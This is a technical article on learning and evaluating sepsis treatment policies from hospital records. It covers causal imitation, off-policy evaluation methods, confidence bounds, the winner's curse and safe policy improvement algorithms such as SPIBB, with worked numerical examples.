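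The doctors admitted 86% of patients, and 55% of their decisions were correct in hindsight. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been correct 60% of the time and missed almost as few serious cases. Clinicians can therefore have knowledge that an algorithm lacks and still make worse decisions on average. A sepsis record contains dozens of measurements, so it may leave out less of what clinicians know than a nine-item score does. The test also treats admission as a prediction, although admitting a patient can change what happens next.

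Computer scientists call the same problem imitation with unobserved confounders. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give the example of learning to drive from drone footage that does not show the tail light of the car in front. In their numerical version, the driver always scores 1, and a perfect copy of the driver's visible behaviour scores 0.5. They prove that copying is sure to work if the imitator has every fact the expert used and no hidden factor affects both the action and the outcome.

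Zhang and colleagues also give a weaker condition that is necessary and sufficient, given a diagram of what causes what. The recorded facts must account for every link between treatment and outcome other than the treatment's own effect. A missing fact that affects only the treatment is therefore harmless. For example, if doctors on the night shift give less fluid out of habit, and nothing else about the night affects survival, the record can leave out the shift. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the approach to several decisions in a row. In both cases, researchers have to draw the diagram from medical knowledge.

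Some hidden factors are invisible to the expert too. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) treats these separately because they distort the learned policy differently. In an example from *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), a gust of wind causes both an eastward reading and the expert's right turn, so the imitator learns to turn right whenever that reading points east. In a hospital, a shortage of infusion pumps could lower the recorded doses, and a model would learn the low doses as if clinicians had preferred them.

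### What the record has to keep

Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, work out exactly which details a dataset must keep for researchers to evaluate a policy for a single decision. A dataset can merge two kinds of patient into one record without losing the policy's value only if both kinds have the same importance sampling weight for each treatment the policy might use. This weight is the new policy's probability of choosing a treatment divided by the clinicians' probability of choosing it.

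For the clinicians' own policy, every weight is 1, so its value can be estimated correctly whatever patient details the record omits. The 25.6% in the example is therefore correct even without severity. For the copy, a treated patient's weight should be 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, if severe and 0.5/0.1, or 5, if mild. Because the record doesn't distinguish the two groups, the copy's value can't be determined. Even an analyst who knew that clinicians treated 90% of one group and 10% of the other, but not which patients belonged to which, could conclude only that between 14% and 59% of patients would die under the copy. Records from more patients would not narrow this range.

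The condition depends on the policy, so a dataset can be much coarser than the original chart and still be sufficient. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with step counts from a study of physical activity, where they asked whether a person had taken fewer than 150 steps in the previous 40 minutes. With the counts grouped into 30-minute bins, they could not tell at 33% to 51% of time points, depending on where the bins began. Adding the 40-minute total let them answer at every time point. Similarly, a sepsis database that averages blood pressure over four hours could also keep the lowest reading, which a clinician may have acted on. Such additions help only if someone recorded the relevant fact.

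### Guarantees with an estimated baseline

*Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* shows how the guarantee changes when researchers have to estimate the clinicians' policy from counts. Take any algorithm that guarantees a loss of at most ζ with error rate δ when it has the true baseline. With the estimated baseline, the error rate rises to δ + 2δ′ and the margin becomes

ζ + (2R / (1 − γ)) × √[(3SA + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / 2N]

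Here R is the largest possible reward, γ the discount factor, S the number of patient states, A the number of treatments, N the number of patients and δ′ the error rate allowed for estimating the baseline. The proof splits the possible loss into how much worse the new policy may be than the estimated baseline and how much worse the estimated baseline may be than the true one. The original guarantee limits the first part, and the added term limits the second.

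No setting of the algorithm can remove the added term. Otherwise, a researcher could take an empty dataset, declare that an ideal doctor had produced it, and obtain a guarantee that the learned policy does as well as that doctor. The term shrinks only as the number of patients grows, not with extra measurements on the same patients, because events within one stay depend on one another.

For sepsis, using the 750 states, 25 treatments, 5% discount and 19,275 patients from Gottesman and colleagues, and setting δ′ to 0.01, the added term comes to about 4,800 points on a scale from −100 to 100. Reducing it to 2 points, or roughly two deaths per 100 patients, would take more than 100 billion patients. The formula describes a worst case, and a version designed for a single reward at the end of the stay would be tighter. As it stands, the theorem shows that a guarantee is possible in principle but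 gives hospitals no usable margin.

The same researchers tested the method on a simulated helicopter, where it did better than the formula suggests. The true baseline scored 2.27 on average. A neural network trained to copy it scored 1.88 when it learned from 10,000 recorded steps and 1.47 when it learned from 3,000. The researchers used these copies as the baseline for the algorithm from *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), which limits how far a policy can depart from the baseline where data are scarce. With the larger datasets, 99.6% of the resulting policies beat the true baseline. With the smaller ones, 76% did, compared with 99% when the algorithm used the true baseline instead of a copy.

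Both the theorem and the simulations assume that the baseline depends only on the recorded state, which is not true in the drug example. As the number of patients grows, the added term shrinks to zero and the estimated baseline approaches treating half of all patients, which still leads to 2.4 more deaths per 100 than the clinicians' care. The theorem also assumes that patients' records are independent, which is doubtful when the same few clinicians treated many of the patients.

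### Is average past care the right bar?

Larger databases usually cover more years, and practice changes over that time. Practice can drift even in trials with a fixed protocol. *Influence of enrollment sequence effect on observed outcomes* (2008) examined two trials of drotrecogin alfa, a sepsis drug that Eli Lilly later withdrew. Patients who enrolled later received treatment earlier and with fewer protocol violations, and the drug's measured effect differed between early and late patients. Eli Lilly funded the analysis and employed some of its authors, so the paper's explanation for the drug's results deserves caution.

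Such drift can turn a safe policy into a harmful one. Suppose 21% of patients in the records died, but a hospital has since reduced its mortality to 18% for similar patients. A policy under which 20% would die improves on the recorded mortality, but adopting it would lead to two more deaths per 100 patients at that hospital. The same can happen without any change over time if the hospital was always better than the average of those in the database. A claim of no harm should therefore compare the policy with the care patients would otherwise receive. Past averages are a substitute for that comparison, and their suitability depends on when and where the data were collected.

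An average over clinicians also sets a low standard if some of them are much better than others. Gottesman and colleagues suggest using these methods to help clinicians "mimic the best doctors at their best moments". But the best doctors are hard to identify, because a doctor who takes the hardest cases will have more deaths, and the record may not show how hard the cases were. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* sets a different, stricter standard by defining an improvement as a policy that is no worse than the baseline in every state. This would protect recorded subgroups whose harm an average can hide, but not the severe patients in the drug example, who share a state with the mild ones.

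A still higher bar is the best that clinicians and an algorithm could achieve together. Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet (2024), in *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, consider rules that take the clinician's intended treatment as an input. The best such rule does at least as well as both the clinicians and the best rule based on the record alone, because these rules include both. *Blessing from Human-AI Interaction* (2022) develops the same idea for reinforcement learning. In the drug example, 90% of the patients whom clinicians intend to treat are severe, so the intention reveals most of what the record omits, and the best rule is to do what the clinician intends. If the record contains every confounder, knowing the intention does not improve the best rule.

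If an algorithm keeps overruling clinicians over a long course of treatment, they may stop forming or reporting honest intentions. Laurendeau and colleagues therefore propose that clinicians treat each patient as usual until a point that depends on the patient's history, after which the algorithm takes over. The best policy of this kind does at least as well on average as either the clinicians or the best algorithm alone. This approach suits cases where clinicians' impressions matter most at the start and later measurements capture more of what clinicians know. Laurendeau and colleagues cite a 1998 trial of blood-thinner dosing in which physicians chose the doses for 79% of patients in the computer group during the first three weeks. That group's clotting measurements stayed closer to target than those of patients under standard care.

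The guarantee applies to the true best policy, which researchers still have to find. Laurendeau and colleagues prove that a standard randomised trial combined with separate records of usual care is not enough to find it without further assumptions. In one design that would work, every patient starts on usual care and enters the trial at a randomly assigned time, and researchers record what clinicians choose until then.

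## Estimating a policy's results without using it on patients

Researchers can measure clinicians' results by counting deaths, but no patient has yet been treated under the new policy, so they have to estimate its value from patients whom clinicians treated in their own way. This is called off-policy evaluation. Importance sampling gives more weight to patients whose treatment happened to agree with the policy. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) builds a model of future outcomes under the policy, and doubly robust estimators combine the two methods. All of these methods need overlap and no unmeasured confounders, and each can fail even when both conditions hold.

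### Reweighting past patients

A stay in intensive care can take many courses. The value of a policy is the sum, over all of them, of the course's probability under the policy times its outcome score. The records show how often each course occurs under clinicians, so importance sampling corrects each patient's score with a weight:

w = (probability of this course under the policy) / (probability of this course under clinicians)

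Each of these probabilities is a product. It multiplies the chance that the patient arrives in a given state, the chance of each treatment, and the chance that the patient responds to each treatment as recorded. Arrival and response don't depend on who chose the treatment, so they cancel:

w = π(a₁|s₁)/b(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂)/b(a₂|s₂) × … × π(a_T|s_T)/b(a_T|s_T)

Here π(a|s) is the policy's probability of choosing treatment a in state s, b(a|s) is the clinicians' probability, and T is the number of decisions. The estimate is the average of w × R over all n patients, where R is the outcome score. It requires no model of the disease, and it is right on average over repeated samples if the clinicians' probabilities are correct.

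Suppose clinicians give a high dose to 20% of patients of a certain kind, and the records contain 100 of these patients. Of the 20 who received the high dose, 15 survived. An evaluation of a policy that always gives the high dose assigns each of the 20 a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and the other 80 a weight of 0. The estimated survival rate is 15 × 5/100 = 75%, which is the rate among patients who received the high dose.

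By chance, 28 of the 100 might have received the high dose, with 21 survivors. The estimate would then be 21 × 5/100 = 105%. Weighted importance sampling avoids such results by dividing by the total weight instead of the number of patients:

V(new) ≈ Σ wR / Σ w

In the example this gives 105/140 = 75%. The weighted form is usually much less noisy, but it is biased in small samples. The bias disappears as the number of patients grows. With only one record, the weight cancels and the estimate is that patient's outcome. If every course of treatment has some chance under both the policy and the clinicians, the average of such one-record estimates is the value of the clinicians' care, whatever policy is being evaluated.

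The two forms also behave differently when overlap fails. Suppose clinicians never gave a tenth of patients the treatment the policy recommends for them. Ordinary importance sampling gives these patients a weight of zero but still counts them in n, so if survival scores 1 and death scores 0, they all in effect count as deaths. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) prove in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* that when scores are never negative, missing overlap can only lower the expected estimate. Weighted importance sampling can overestimate the policy's results, because it drops these patients from both sums and gives the survival rate of everyone else.

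### How many patients the estimate rests on

Three days of treatment involve 18 decisions if clinicians choose a dose every four hours. If a policy recommends one dose in each state, a patient counts toward the estimate of its results only if clinicians chose that dose all 18 times. The table shows how many of 20,000 patients would match, depending on how likely clinicians were to choose the policy's dose at each step.

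| Clinicians' probability of the policy's dose | Share matching all 18 times | Matching patients | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15% | 3,002 | 6.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.8% | 360 | 55.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.16% | 33 | 614 |
| 0.5 | 0.0004% | 0.08 | 262,144 |
| 0.3 | 0.00000004% | 0.000008 | 2.6 billion |

If clinicians choose the policy's treatment with probability 0.8 at each decision, 98% of patients contribute nothing to the estimate. If 80% of the 360 patients treated as the policy recommends throughout survived, the weighted estimate would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way at 95% confidence. That is too wide to rule out two extra deaths per 100 patients. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 340,000 patients in total. If the probability were 0.3, researchers would need 2.6 billion patients to expect a single match.

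When weights are unequal, the number of matching patients overstates the information in the data. Researchers therefore report the effective sample size:

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted patients that would give the same precision. For 360 patients with equal weights, it is 360. If 99 patients have a weight of 1 and one patient has a weight of 99, it is 198²/9,900, or about 4, because that one patient has half the total weight.

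The precision of an estimate depends on the effective sample size, not the percentage of patients it represents. With 80% survival, an effective sample size equal to 10% of the patients gives a margin of error of about 2 points for 20,000 patients and about 11 points for 500. A common rule of thumb still requires at least 10%. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of drugs after stroke, fell far short of that, with an effective sample size of about 94 out of 44,894 patients.

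The effective sample size can also be misleadingly high, because it reflects only the weights that occurred. In a simulated control task with 20 decisions, Thomas and colleagues found that the largest weighted score among 100,000 runs was about 316. Scores of about 2.5 billion were possible, and one such run would have completely changed the estimate.

One way to keep more patients in the estimate is to soften the policy by letting it choose other doses a small part of the time, as the AI Clinician's developers did. Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe a typical version in which the policy gives its preferred dose 99% of the time and divides the other 1% among the remaining doses. The estimate then applies to the softened policy, whose value they say is usually close enough to the original policy's.

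How closely the softened policy matches the original depends on the length of the stay. If clinicians in the example with probability 0.8 spread their other choices evenly over the remaining 24 doses, softening by 1% raises the expected effective sample size from 360 to about 510, but the softened policy departs from the original at least once in 17% of stays. Softening by 10% raises the expected effective sample size to about 6,700 but causes a departure in 85% of stays, so most of the apparent gain in precision comes from evaluating a different policy.

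Another option is to cap the weights, which keeps a single patient from dominating the estimate but adds some bias. Sun and Tang capped each patient's weight at 1.438 to the power of the number of decisions in the stay, which is about 690 for 18 decisions.

A third option is to depart from clinicians' decisions only where the choice seems to affect the outcome. In a study of diuretics, Lee and colleagues grouped patients' conditions into 60 states and let clinicians decide in the 36 where the choice appeared to make little difference to survival. The resulting policy went against the clinicians' majority choice in only two states. On 6,805 hospital stays, its effective sample size was 3,168. Without this restriction, none of the candidate policies had an effective sample size of at least 10% of the number of patients used for validation. The restriction makes the estimate more precise by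 limiting how much the policy can change, which also limits how much it can improve.

### Fitted Q-evaluation

FQE doesn't need any patient to match the policy throughout a stay. Its inputs are the rows of the prepared table, each with a state, a treatment, a reward and the next state, together with the policy. It estimates Q(s, a), the future reward expected if a patient in state s receives treatment a now and the policy chooses every treatment after that. The steps are:

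1. Set Q to zero for every state and treatment.
2. For each row, calculate a target: the recorded reward plus γ times the average Q in the next state under the policy's choices.
3. Fit a regression model that predicts these targets from the state and treatment, and use it as the new Q.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, usually at least once for each decision in a stay.
5. Average Q over patients' first states, using the treatments the policy would choose there.

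The first round learns the immediate rewards, and each later round carries them one step further back. Suppose a patient is unstable at noon, receives no vasopressor and dies, but the policy would have given the drug. If the current model estimates a 70% chance of survival for such patients when they receive it and the policy chooses their treatment for the rest of the stay, the target for the morning's treatment is 0.70 before discounting, even though this patient died.

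FQE thus joins the morning of one patient to the afternoon of another. In the example with probability 0.3, no patient's treatment matches the policy 18 times in a row, but about 108,000 of the 360,000 individual decisions match it. FQE can learn from all of these, and the others also help it fit the model. But joining stays this way is valid only if the state contains everything in a patient's past that affects the future. For example, if the record omits how long a patient has been in shock, FQE may join the morning of a patient who has just deteriorated to the afternoon of one who has been ill for days.

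FQE also gives no warning when overlap fails. A regression model will predict an outcome for any combination of state and treatment, even ones that never occur in the records. When no patient's recorded treatments match a policy, importance sampling gives a visibly useless estimate, while FQE may give one that looks precise. Jiang and Li (2015) argue in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that regression-based estimates are hard to trust because the bias from choosing an unsuitable model is generally hard to measure from the data.

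Errors can also build up, because each round fits its model to the previous round's predictions as if they were correct. If every round overstates survival by one percentage point and there is no discounting, the estimate is 18 points too high after 18 rounds. Rounds can also understate survival, and errors in different directions may cancel. FQE also takes a lot of computation, since each candidate policy needs its own series of models.

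### Combining the two

Doubly robust estimators start with a model's prediction and use importance weights to correct it. For a single decision, Jiang and Li give the formula

V̂(s) + w × (R − Q̂(s, a))

where Q̂(s, a) is the model's prediction for the treatment the patient received and V̂(s) is its prediction for the policy's choice. The estimate is the average over patients.

Suppose the policy always gives a certain dose, which clinicians choose 80% of the time, and the model predicts 78% survival with that dose when the true figure is 74%. A patient who received another dose counts as 0.78. A patient who received the policy's dose has a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and counts as 0.78 + 1.25 × 0.22 = 1.055 after surviving, or 0.78 − 1.25 × 0.78 = −0.195 after dying. The average over many patients is 0.74, so the correction removes the model's error.

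The method gets its name because the estimate approaches the truth if either the model or the estimated probabilities of clinicians' choices are right. If both are wrong, some error remains. Suppose clinicians chose the policy's dose 60% of the time, but the analyst believes it was 80%. The correction then removes three of the four percentage points of error, and the estimate is 75%.

For longer stays, the calculation works backwards from the last decision and applies the same correction at each step:

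V_DR(t) = V̂(s_t) + w_t × (r_t + γV_DR(t+1) − Q̂(s_t, a_t))

Here w_t is the weight for the decision at step t alone. These weights still multiply over the stay, so the correction can be very noisy. Jiang and Li prove that a good model reduces only the noise from clinicians' varying choices, so the noise from chance in patients' outcomes remains. In the 18-decision example with probability 0.8, if survival depends purely on chance in the last interval, the standard error would be 2.1 percentage points even with a perfect model. Weighted importance sampling also achieves 2.1 points in this case, while ordinary importance sampling has a standard error of 4.7. The model helps more when a patient's prospects become clear gradually.

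In *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas and Brunskill extended the doubly robust approach and reported errors often orders of magnitude smaller than those of earlier methods. Such gains depend on the problem. In the sepsis simulations described below, a doubly robust estimator did worse than either of the methods it combined.

### From an estimate to a lower bound

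Besides a good estimate, a guarantee requires a lower bound on the policy's true value that has a probability of at most δ of being too high. Thomas and colleagues call finding this bound high-confidence off-policy evaluation. They treat the weighted scores w × R as independent measurements whose true average is the policy's value, and apply a concentration inequality, a theorem that limits how much a sample average is likely to differ from the true average.

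The simplest is Hoeffding's inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ,

V(new) ≥ estimate − b × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where b is the largest possible weighted score. With 20,000 patients, survival scored as 0 or 1 and δ = 0.05, the subtracted term is about 0.009 if no weight exceeds 1. In the 18-decision example the largest weight is 0.8⁻¹⁸, or about 55, and the term grows to about 0.48. An estimated survival rate of 80% would then guarantee only 32%. Bringing the term down to two percentage points would take about 11.5 million patients.

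Hoeffding's inequality considers only the largest score that could occur. The empirical Bernstein inequality also uses how much the observed scores vary, so it gives a tighter bound when most of them are small. A t-test assumes that the average follows a bell curve. Bootstrapping draws thousands of new samples from the recorded patients and looks at how the estimate varies among them. For the same 20,000 patients, the results would be:

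| Method | Lower bound for an estimate of 80% | Type of bound |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 32% | exact |
| Empirical Bernstein | 65% | exact |
| t-test | 72% | approximate |
| Bootstrap | close to the t-test | approximate |

An exact bound keeps the error rate at or below δ for any number of patients, while an approximate bound may let it exceed δ, especially in small samples. Even the t-test's bound of 72% would be of little use to a hospital where 79% of patients already survive, because it leaves open the possibility of seven more deaths per 100.

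The exact bounds get much worse when a few enormous weights are possible. To limit this, Thomas and colleagues replace every weighted score above some threshold with the threshold. Capping never raises the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the original. They choose the threshold using a twentieth of the data and calculate the bound from the rest.

On the simulated control task mentioned above, where values lie between 0 and 1 and the average weighted score was 0.191, the capped method gave a lower bound of 0.154. The empirical Bernstein bound was −129,703 and Hoeffding's was −5,831,000, both far below the lowest possible value of 0. In a simulation of online advertising with 20 decisions and only two choices at each, the capped method needed about 2 million visitors to show that a better policy was an improvement. Sepsis databases have far fewer patients,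 in the tens of thousands, and usually 25 treatments to choose from at each decision.

Approximate methods need less data. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) cites earlier work in which bootstrapping was about ten times as data-efficient as concentration inequalities, and proposes combining it with a learned model of the environment. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* compared the approaches on artificial data with a long upper tail, like that of importance weights, using samples of 20 to 2,000 and an allowed error rate of 5%. The capped bound never failed in 100,000 trials, which shows how cautious it is. The t-test's error rate started below 5% and approached it as samples grew, while that of a bootstrap designed for skewed data stayed near 5% throughout. Approximate bounds therefore seem reasonable when many patients contribute to the estimate, but less so when the effective sample size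 is 5, because a bootstrap can then only resample the outcomes of a few patients.

None of these inequalities applies directly to weighted importance sampling, because every patient's contribution depends on the total weight. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (2020) derives a lower bound for single decisions that accounts for the method's bias. None of these bounds covers errors in the behaviour model, so even the "exact" ones are exact only in a limited sense in hospitals.

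### Which estimates rank policies correctly

Researchers usually train many versions of a policy and have to pick one, so they need a method that ranks them correctly, even if its estimates are all too high or too low. Tang and Wiens tested ranking with a sepsis simulator in which they could calculate every policy's true value. The simulator tracks diabetes status and four vital signs, and offers eight combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors and ventilation. They trained 96 policies with different settings, evaluated them on records of 10,000 simulated patients, and repeated the experiment ten times.

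The table gives the average rank correlation between the estimates and the true values, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relationship.

| Method | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| FQE | 0.89 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 |
| Simulation from a learned model of patients | 0.66 |
| Doubly robust, using FQE | 0.64 |

The learning algorithm's own estimates of its policies' values had a correlation below 0.3, so they are a poor guide to which policy is best. The doubly robust method sometimes chose a policy more than 0.5 below the best one, on a scale from −1 for death to +1 for survival. But all the methods included a nearly optimal policy among their top five. Tang and Wiens therefore suggest using weighted importance sampling to narrow the field and FQE to choose among the rest. Narrowing the field to 24 policies this way worked at least as well as running FQE on all 96,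 with less computation, except when the evaluation data were very limited.

The simulation gave FQE favorable conditions. Treatments in the main experiment were random, so every kind of patient received every treatment, and the state included everything that affected the outcome. Neither is true of hospital records. A good ranking also doesn't guarantee that a policy does no harm. If FQE overstated every policy's survival rate by ten percentage points, it would still rank the policies perfectly, but a policy worse than the clinicians' could appear better.

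Results on real sepsis data are less stable. *Position* (2024), a paper calling for a reassessment of the field, reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. The apparent performance of learning algorithms changed substantially with the evaluation measure and how the researchers set up the decision problem. Policies that chose treatments at random sometimes scored higher than learned ones. The experiments cannot show which evaluation was right, because nobody knows the true values of these policies. Still, a ranking that depends on the measure and the problem setup is weak evidence for any one policy.

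### Choosing the best of many policies

Picking the policy with the highest estimate adds an upward bias, which economists call the winner's curse. Suppose 100 policies all have a true survival rate of 79%, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points. The highest estimate will be about 84% on average. A researcher who reports it will claim that the policy saves five lives per 100 patients when it saves none. Estimates from the same patients usually err in the same direction, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

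The number of candidate policies can be very large. *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* (Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues, 2024) used records of 1,118 intensive-care admissions to develop ventilator policies for COVID-19. The researchers trained 69,120 models and derived 138,240 policies from them, or more than 120 per admission. Of these, 17,182 scored well at first, but 44% of that group did poorly when the researchers changed the relative weight of short-term and final outcomes in the reward. This is a useful check on whether a policy depends on one particular reward, but it doesn't test the winning policy on new patients.

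The standard remedy is to set some patients aside, choose a policy without using their records, and then evaluate that policy on those records once. In the example with 100 equal policies, the estimate from these patients would average 79%, the correct value. The test also keeps its stated error rate, because it is applied to only one policy.

Testing a policy only on patients who were set aside makes the estimate less precise. In the 18-decision example, setting aside a fifth of the 20,000 patients leaves about 72 who match the policy, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Setting aside four fifths leaves 288, with a margin of just under 5. Thomas and colleagues recommend the larger test set, but it leaves much less data for finding a good policy. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) gives up some expected benefit when choosing the policy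 for a better chance that the later test will detect an improvement.

Lee and colleagues chose their diuretic policy using patients from 2015 to 2018 and tested it on patients from 2019, so the test would also reflect any changes in practice by then. The estimated death rate fell from 6.2% under clinicians to 5.7% under the policy. The 95% interval for the reduction ran from −0.03 to 1.05 percentage points, so it narrowly includes zero benefit. For the 2,152 stays that included one of the two states where the policy went against the majority, the estimated rate fell from 3.8% to 2.2%. That comparison needs more caution, because earlier treatment may influence which patients reach those states.

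Setting patients aside works less well for methods that depend on a model. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that the bias can survive even if researchers fit separate models for choosing and evaluating a policy, because both models may share a systematic error. In sepsis, for example, models fitted to separate halves of the records could share the error that led Gottesman and colleagues' algorithm to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. A policy chosen using the first model would then also look good when evaluated with the second.

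Bastani and colleagues simulated assigning refugees to cities when no policy could improve on random assignment. Model-based evaluation still estimated employment gains of around 60%. FQE could have the same problem, since it also relies on a fitted model. They recommend importance weighting on held-out data instead, but their argument assumes that the original treatments were random and their probabilities known. Hospital data do not meet those conditions, so neither approach is fully reliable there.

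Doubly robust estimates can also make a policy look too good. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) finds that this happens to policies for allocating a limited resource when the same data are used for learning and evaluation. Refitting only the outcome model on separate data doesn't solve the problem, because the policy was already fitted to chance patterns in the evaluation data. Learning a new policy on each part of the data and testing it on the rest reduces the bias. However, this measures how well the learning procedure works on average, while a hospital wants to know how well the particular policy it would use works.

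A November 2026 sepsis study used both doubly robust estimation and FQE. Pei and colleagues trained a language model to imitate clinicians' doses in MIMIC, and a separate model chose among the proposed doses based on predicted long-term outcomes. The researchers could calculate the combined policy's exact probability of choosing each dose, which importance weights require. On held-out patients, the doubly robust estimate of the policy's value was 0.214 higher than the clinicians' on the study's scale (95% interval for the difference, 0.091 to 0.300), and FQE gave a consistent result.

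The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The study capped large importance weights, which keeps a doubly robust estimate closer to its underlying model. If that model resembles the one used in FQE, the two estimates will agree whether or not the model is right. Pei and colleagues report that their policy needed fewer capped weights than one that simply picked the dose with the highest predicted value, but acknowledge that choosing among clinician-like doses doesn't ensure that the records contain enough similar patients who received the chosen dose. Where such patients are scarce, the doubly robust correction has little data for detecting errors in the model.

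## Algorithms that promise to do no worse than the baseline

Safe policy improvement algorithms compare the new policy with clinicians' past choices during learning, not only once the policy is finished, and fall back on those choices where the records contain too little data to justify a change. The algorithms differ mainly in how much of the new policy they discard when they fall back: some discard all of it, others only a single dose for a single kind of patient.

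### Accepting or refusing the whole policy

Thomas and colleagues treat a new policy as a candidate that must pass a test. The user sets an error rate δ and a minimum acceptable value, for instance the value of the clinicians' policy minus the margin ζ. The algorithm uses a fifth of the patients to find a candidate and the rest to calculate a lower confidence bound on its value. If the bound reaches this minimum, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the hospital carries on as before.

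The algorithm runs the test only once, so it needs a candidate that is likely to pass. The policy with the highest estimated value may have a very low bound if few past patients received the treatment it recommends. The algorithm therefore uses the training patients to predict each policy's bound, then picks the policy with the highest estimated value among those predicted to pass.

With few patients, this search tends to find policies that look good by chance and then fail. Thomas and colleagues reduce the problem by considering only mixtures, which follow the new policy with probability α at each decision and the original policy otherwise. In the earlier example of 18-decision stays where clinicians chose the policy's dose 30% of the time, setting α to 0.1 raises the expected effective sample size from practically zero to about 13,200 of the 20,000 patients. But only about two of the 18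 decisions then come from the new policy, so mixing removes most of any benefit along with the uncertainty.

This approach often returns no new policy. In the earlier example, the t-test gave a lower bound of 72%, so a hospital where 79% of patients survive would get no new policy unless it accepted a very wide margin.

### Comparing policies under the same assumptions

Rejecting a candidate policy also discards any improvements it contains. A policy might clearly improve care for common kinds of patients but fail the test because its effects on rare ones are uncertain. In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow (2016) set out to combine the new policy with the baseline state by state.

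They first estimate how likely each treatment is to move a patient from one state to another, and put an error limit around each estimate. Any set of probabilities within these limits, written ξ, is a possible description of how patients respond. The algorithm then looks for the policy π that solves

max over π of min over ξ of [V(π, ξ) − V(baseline, ξ)]

For each policy, the algorithm finds the probabilities within the limits that make the policy compare worst with the baseline. It then picks the policy whose worst comparison is best. The baseline scores zero against itself, so the chosen policy's worst score can't be below zero. If the true probabilities lie within the limits, the chosen policy is no worse than the baseline.

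Both values in the formula use the same ξ. Suppose a change to the first dose is certain to save one more patient per 100, but later events leave survival under usual care anywhere between 70% and 90%. Survival under the new policy is then between 71% and 91%. A test that compares the new policy's worst case with the baseline's best case would reject the new policy, because 71% is less than 90%. It would reject even the baseline compared with itself, because 70% is less than 90%. Petrik and colleagues' formula instead compares the two policies under each description in turn, and the gain is one percentage point every time.

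The best guarantee may require choosing treatments at random. Suppose there are two possible descriptions of how patients respond to treatment. Treatment A gains one point over the baseline under the first and nothing under the second, and treatment B does the reverse. Neither treatment alone guarantees a gain, but giving each to a randomly chosen half of the patients guarantees an average gain of half a point.

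Petrik and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Their practical version assumes that the records show without error how patients respond to the baseline's treatments, because those treatments usually have the most data. Laroche and colleagues object that if the baseline has some chance of choosing each treatment in every state, this assumption removes all uncertainty and leaves ordinary reinforcement learning. Clinicians come close to this case when they give similar patients many different doses.

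### Keeping the baseline where data are scarce

Laroche and colleagues replace the hard optimisation with a counting rule. Their algorithm, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), changes the probability of a treatment only if the records contain at least N examples of it in that state. It works as follows:

1. Count how often each treatment occurs in each state, and mark every pair with fewer than N examples as uncertain.
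2. Estimate the value of each treatment in each state under the current policy, starting with the baseline.
3. Give each uncertain treatment the same probability as the baseline does.
4. Give all the remaining probability to the treatment with the highest estimated value among those with at least N examples.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the policy stops changing.

In a hypothetical state, clinicians gave a low dose 400 times, a medium dose 60 times and a high dose 3 times. For simplicity, this is the last decision of the stay.

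| Dose | Patients | Survivors | Clinicians | Ordinary learning | SPIBB, N = 50 | SPIBB, N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 400 | 312 (78%) | 86.4% | 0% | 0% | 86.4% |
| Medium | 60 | 49 (82%) | 13.0% | 0% | 99.4% | 13.0% |
| High | 3 | 3 (100%) | 0.6% | 100% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The last four columns give the probability of each dose. Ordinary learning gives everyone the high dose because all three patients who received it survived. If the true survival rate with that dose were 60%, three out of three would still survive about 22% of the time. SPIBB does not use this evidence and leaves the probability of the high dose at 0.6%.

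SPIBB moves nearly everyone from the low dose to the medium one when N is 50, but changes nothing when N is 100. The evidence for the medium dose is weak, since a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in four if the two doses were equally good. SPIBB checks how many patients received a dose but doesn't test whether the difference between doses is statistically reliable, so its protection depends on N being large enough.

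Laroche and colleagues also tried a variant that can lower the probability of an uncertain treatment but not raise it. If only one of the three high-dose patients had survived, this variant would have stopped using the high dose. It did better than the original in most of their experiments, but the safety theorem doesn't cover it. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* replaces the fixed threshold with a limit on the total departure from the baseline, and changes to less certain treatments count more toward that limit.

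### What the theorem requires at hospital scale

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the original SPIBB policy is worse than the baseline by no more than

ζ = (4V_max / (1 − γ)) × √[(2/N) × ln(2SA × 2^S / δ)] − G

Here V_max is the largest possible value, γ the discount factor, S the number of states and A the number of treatments. G is the policy's estimated gain over the baseline, calculated from the same records. The theorem assumes that the baseline's probabilities are known, and estimating them adds another term.

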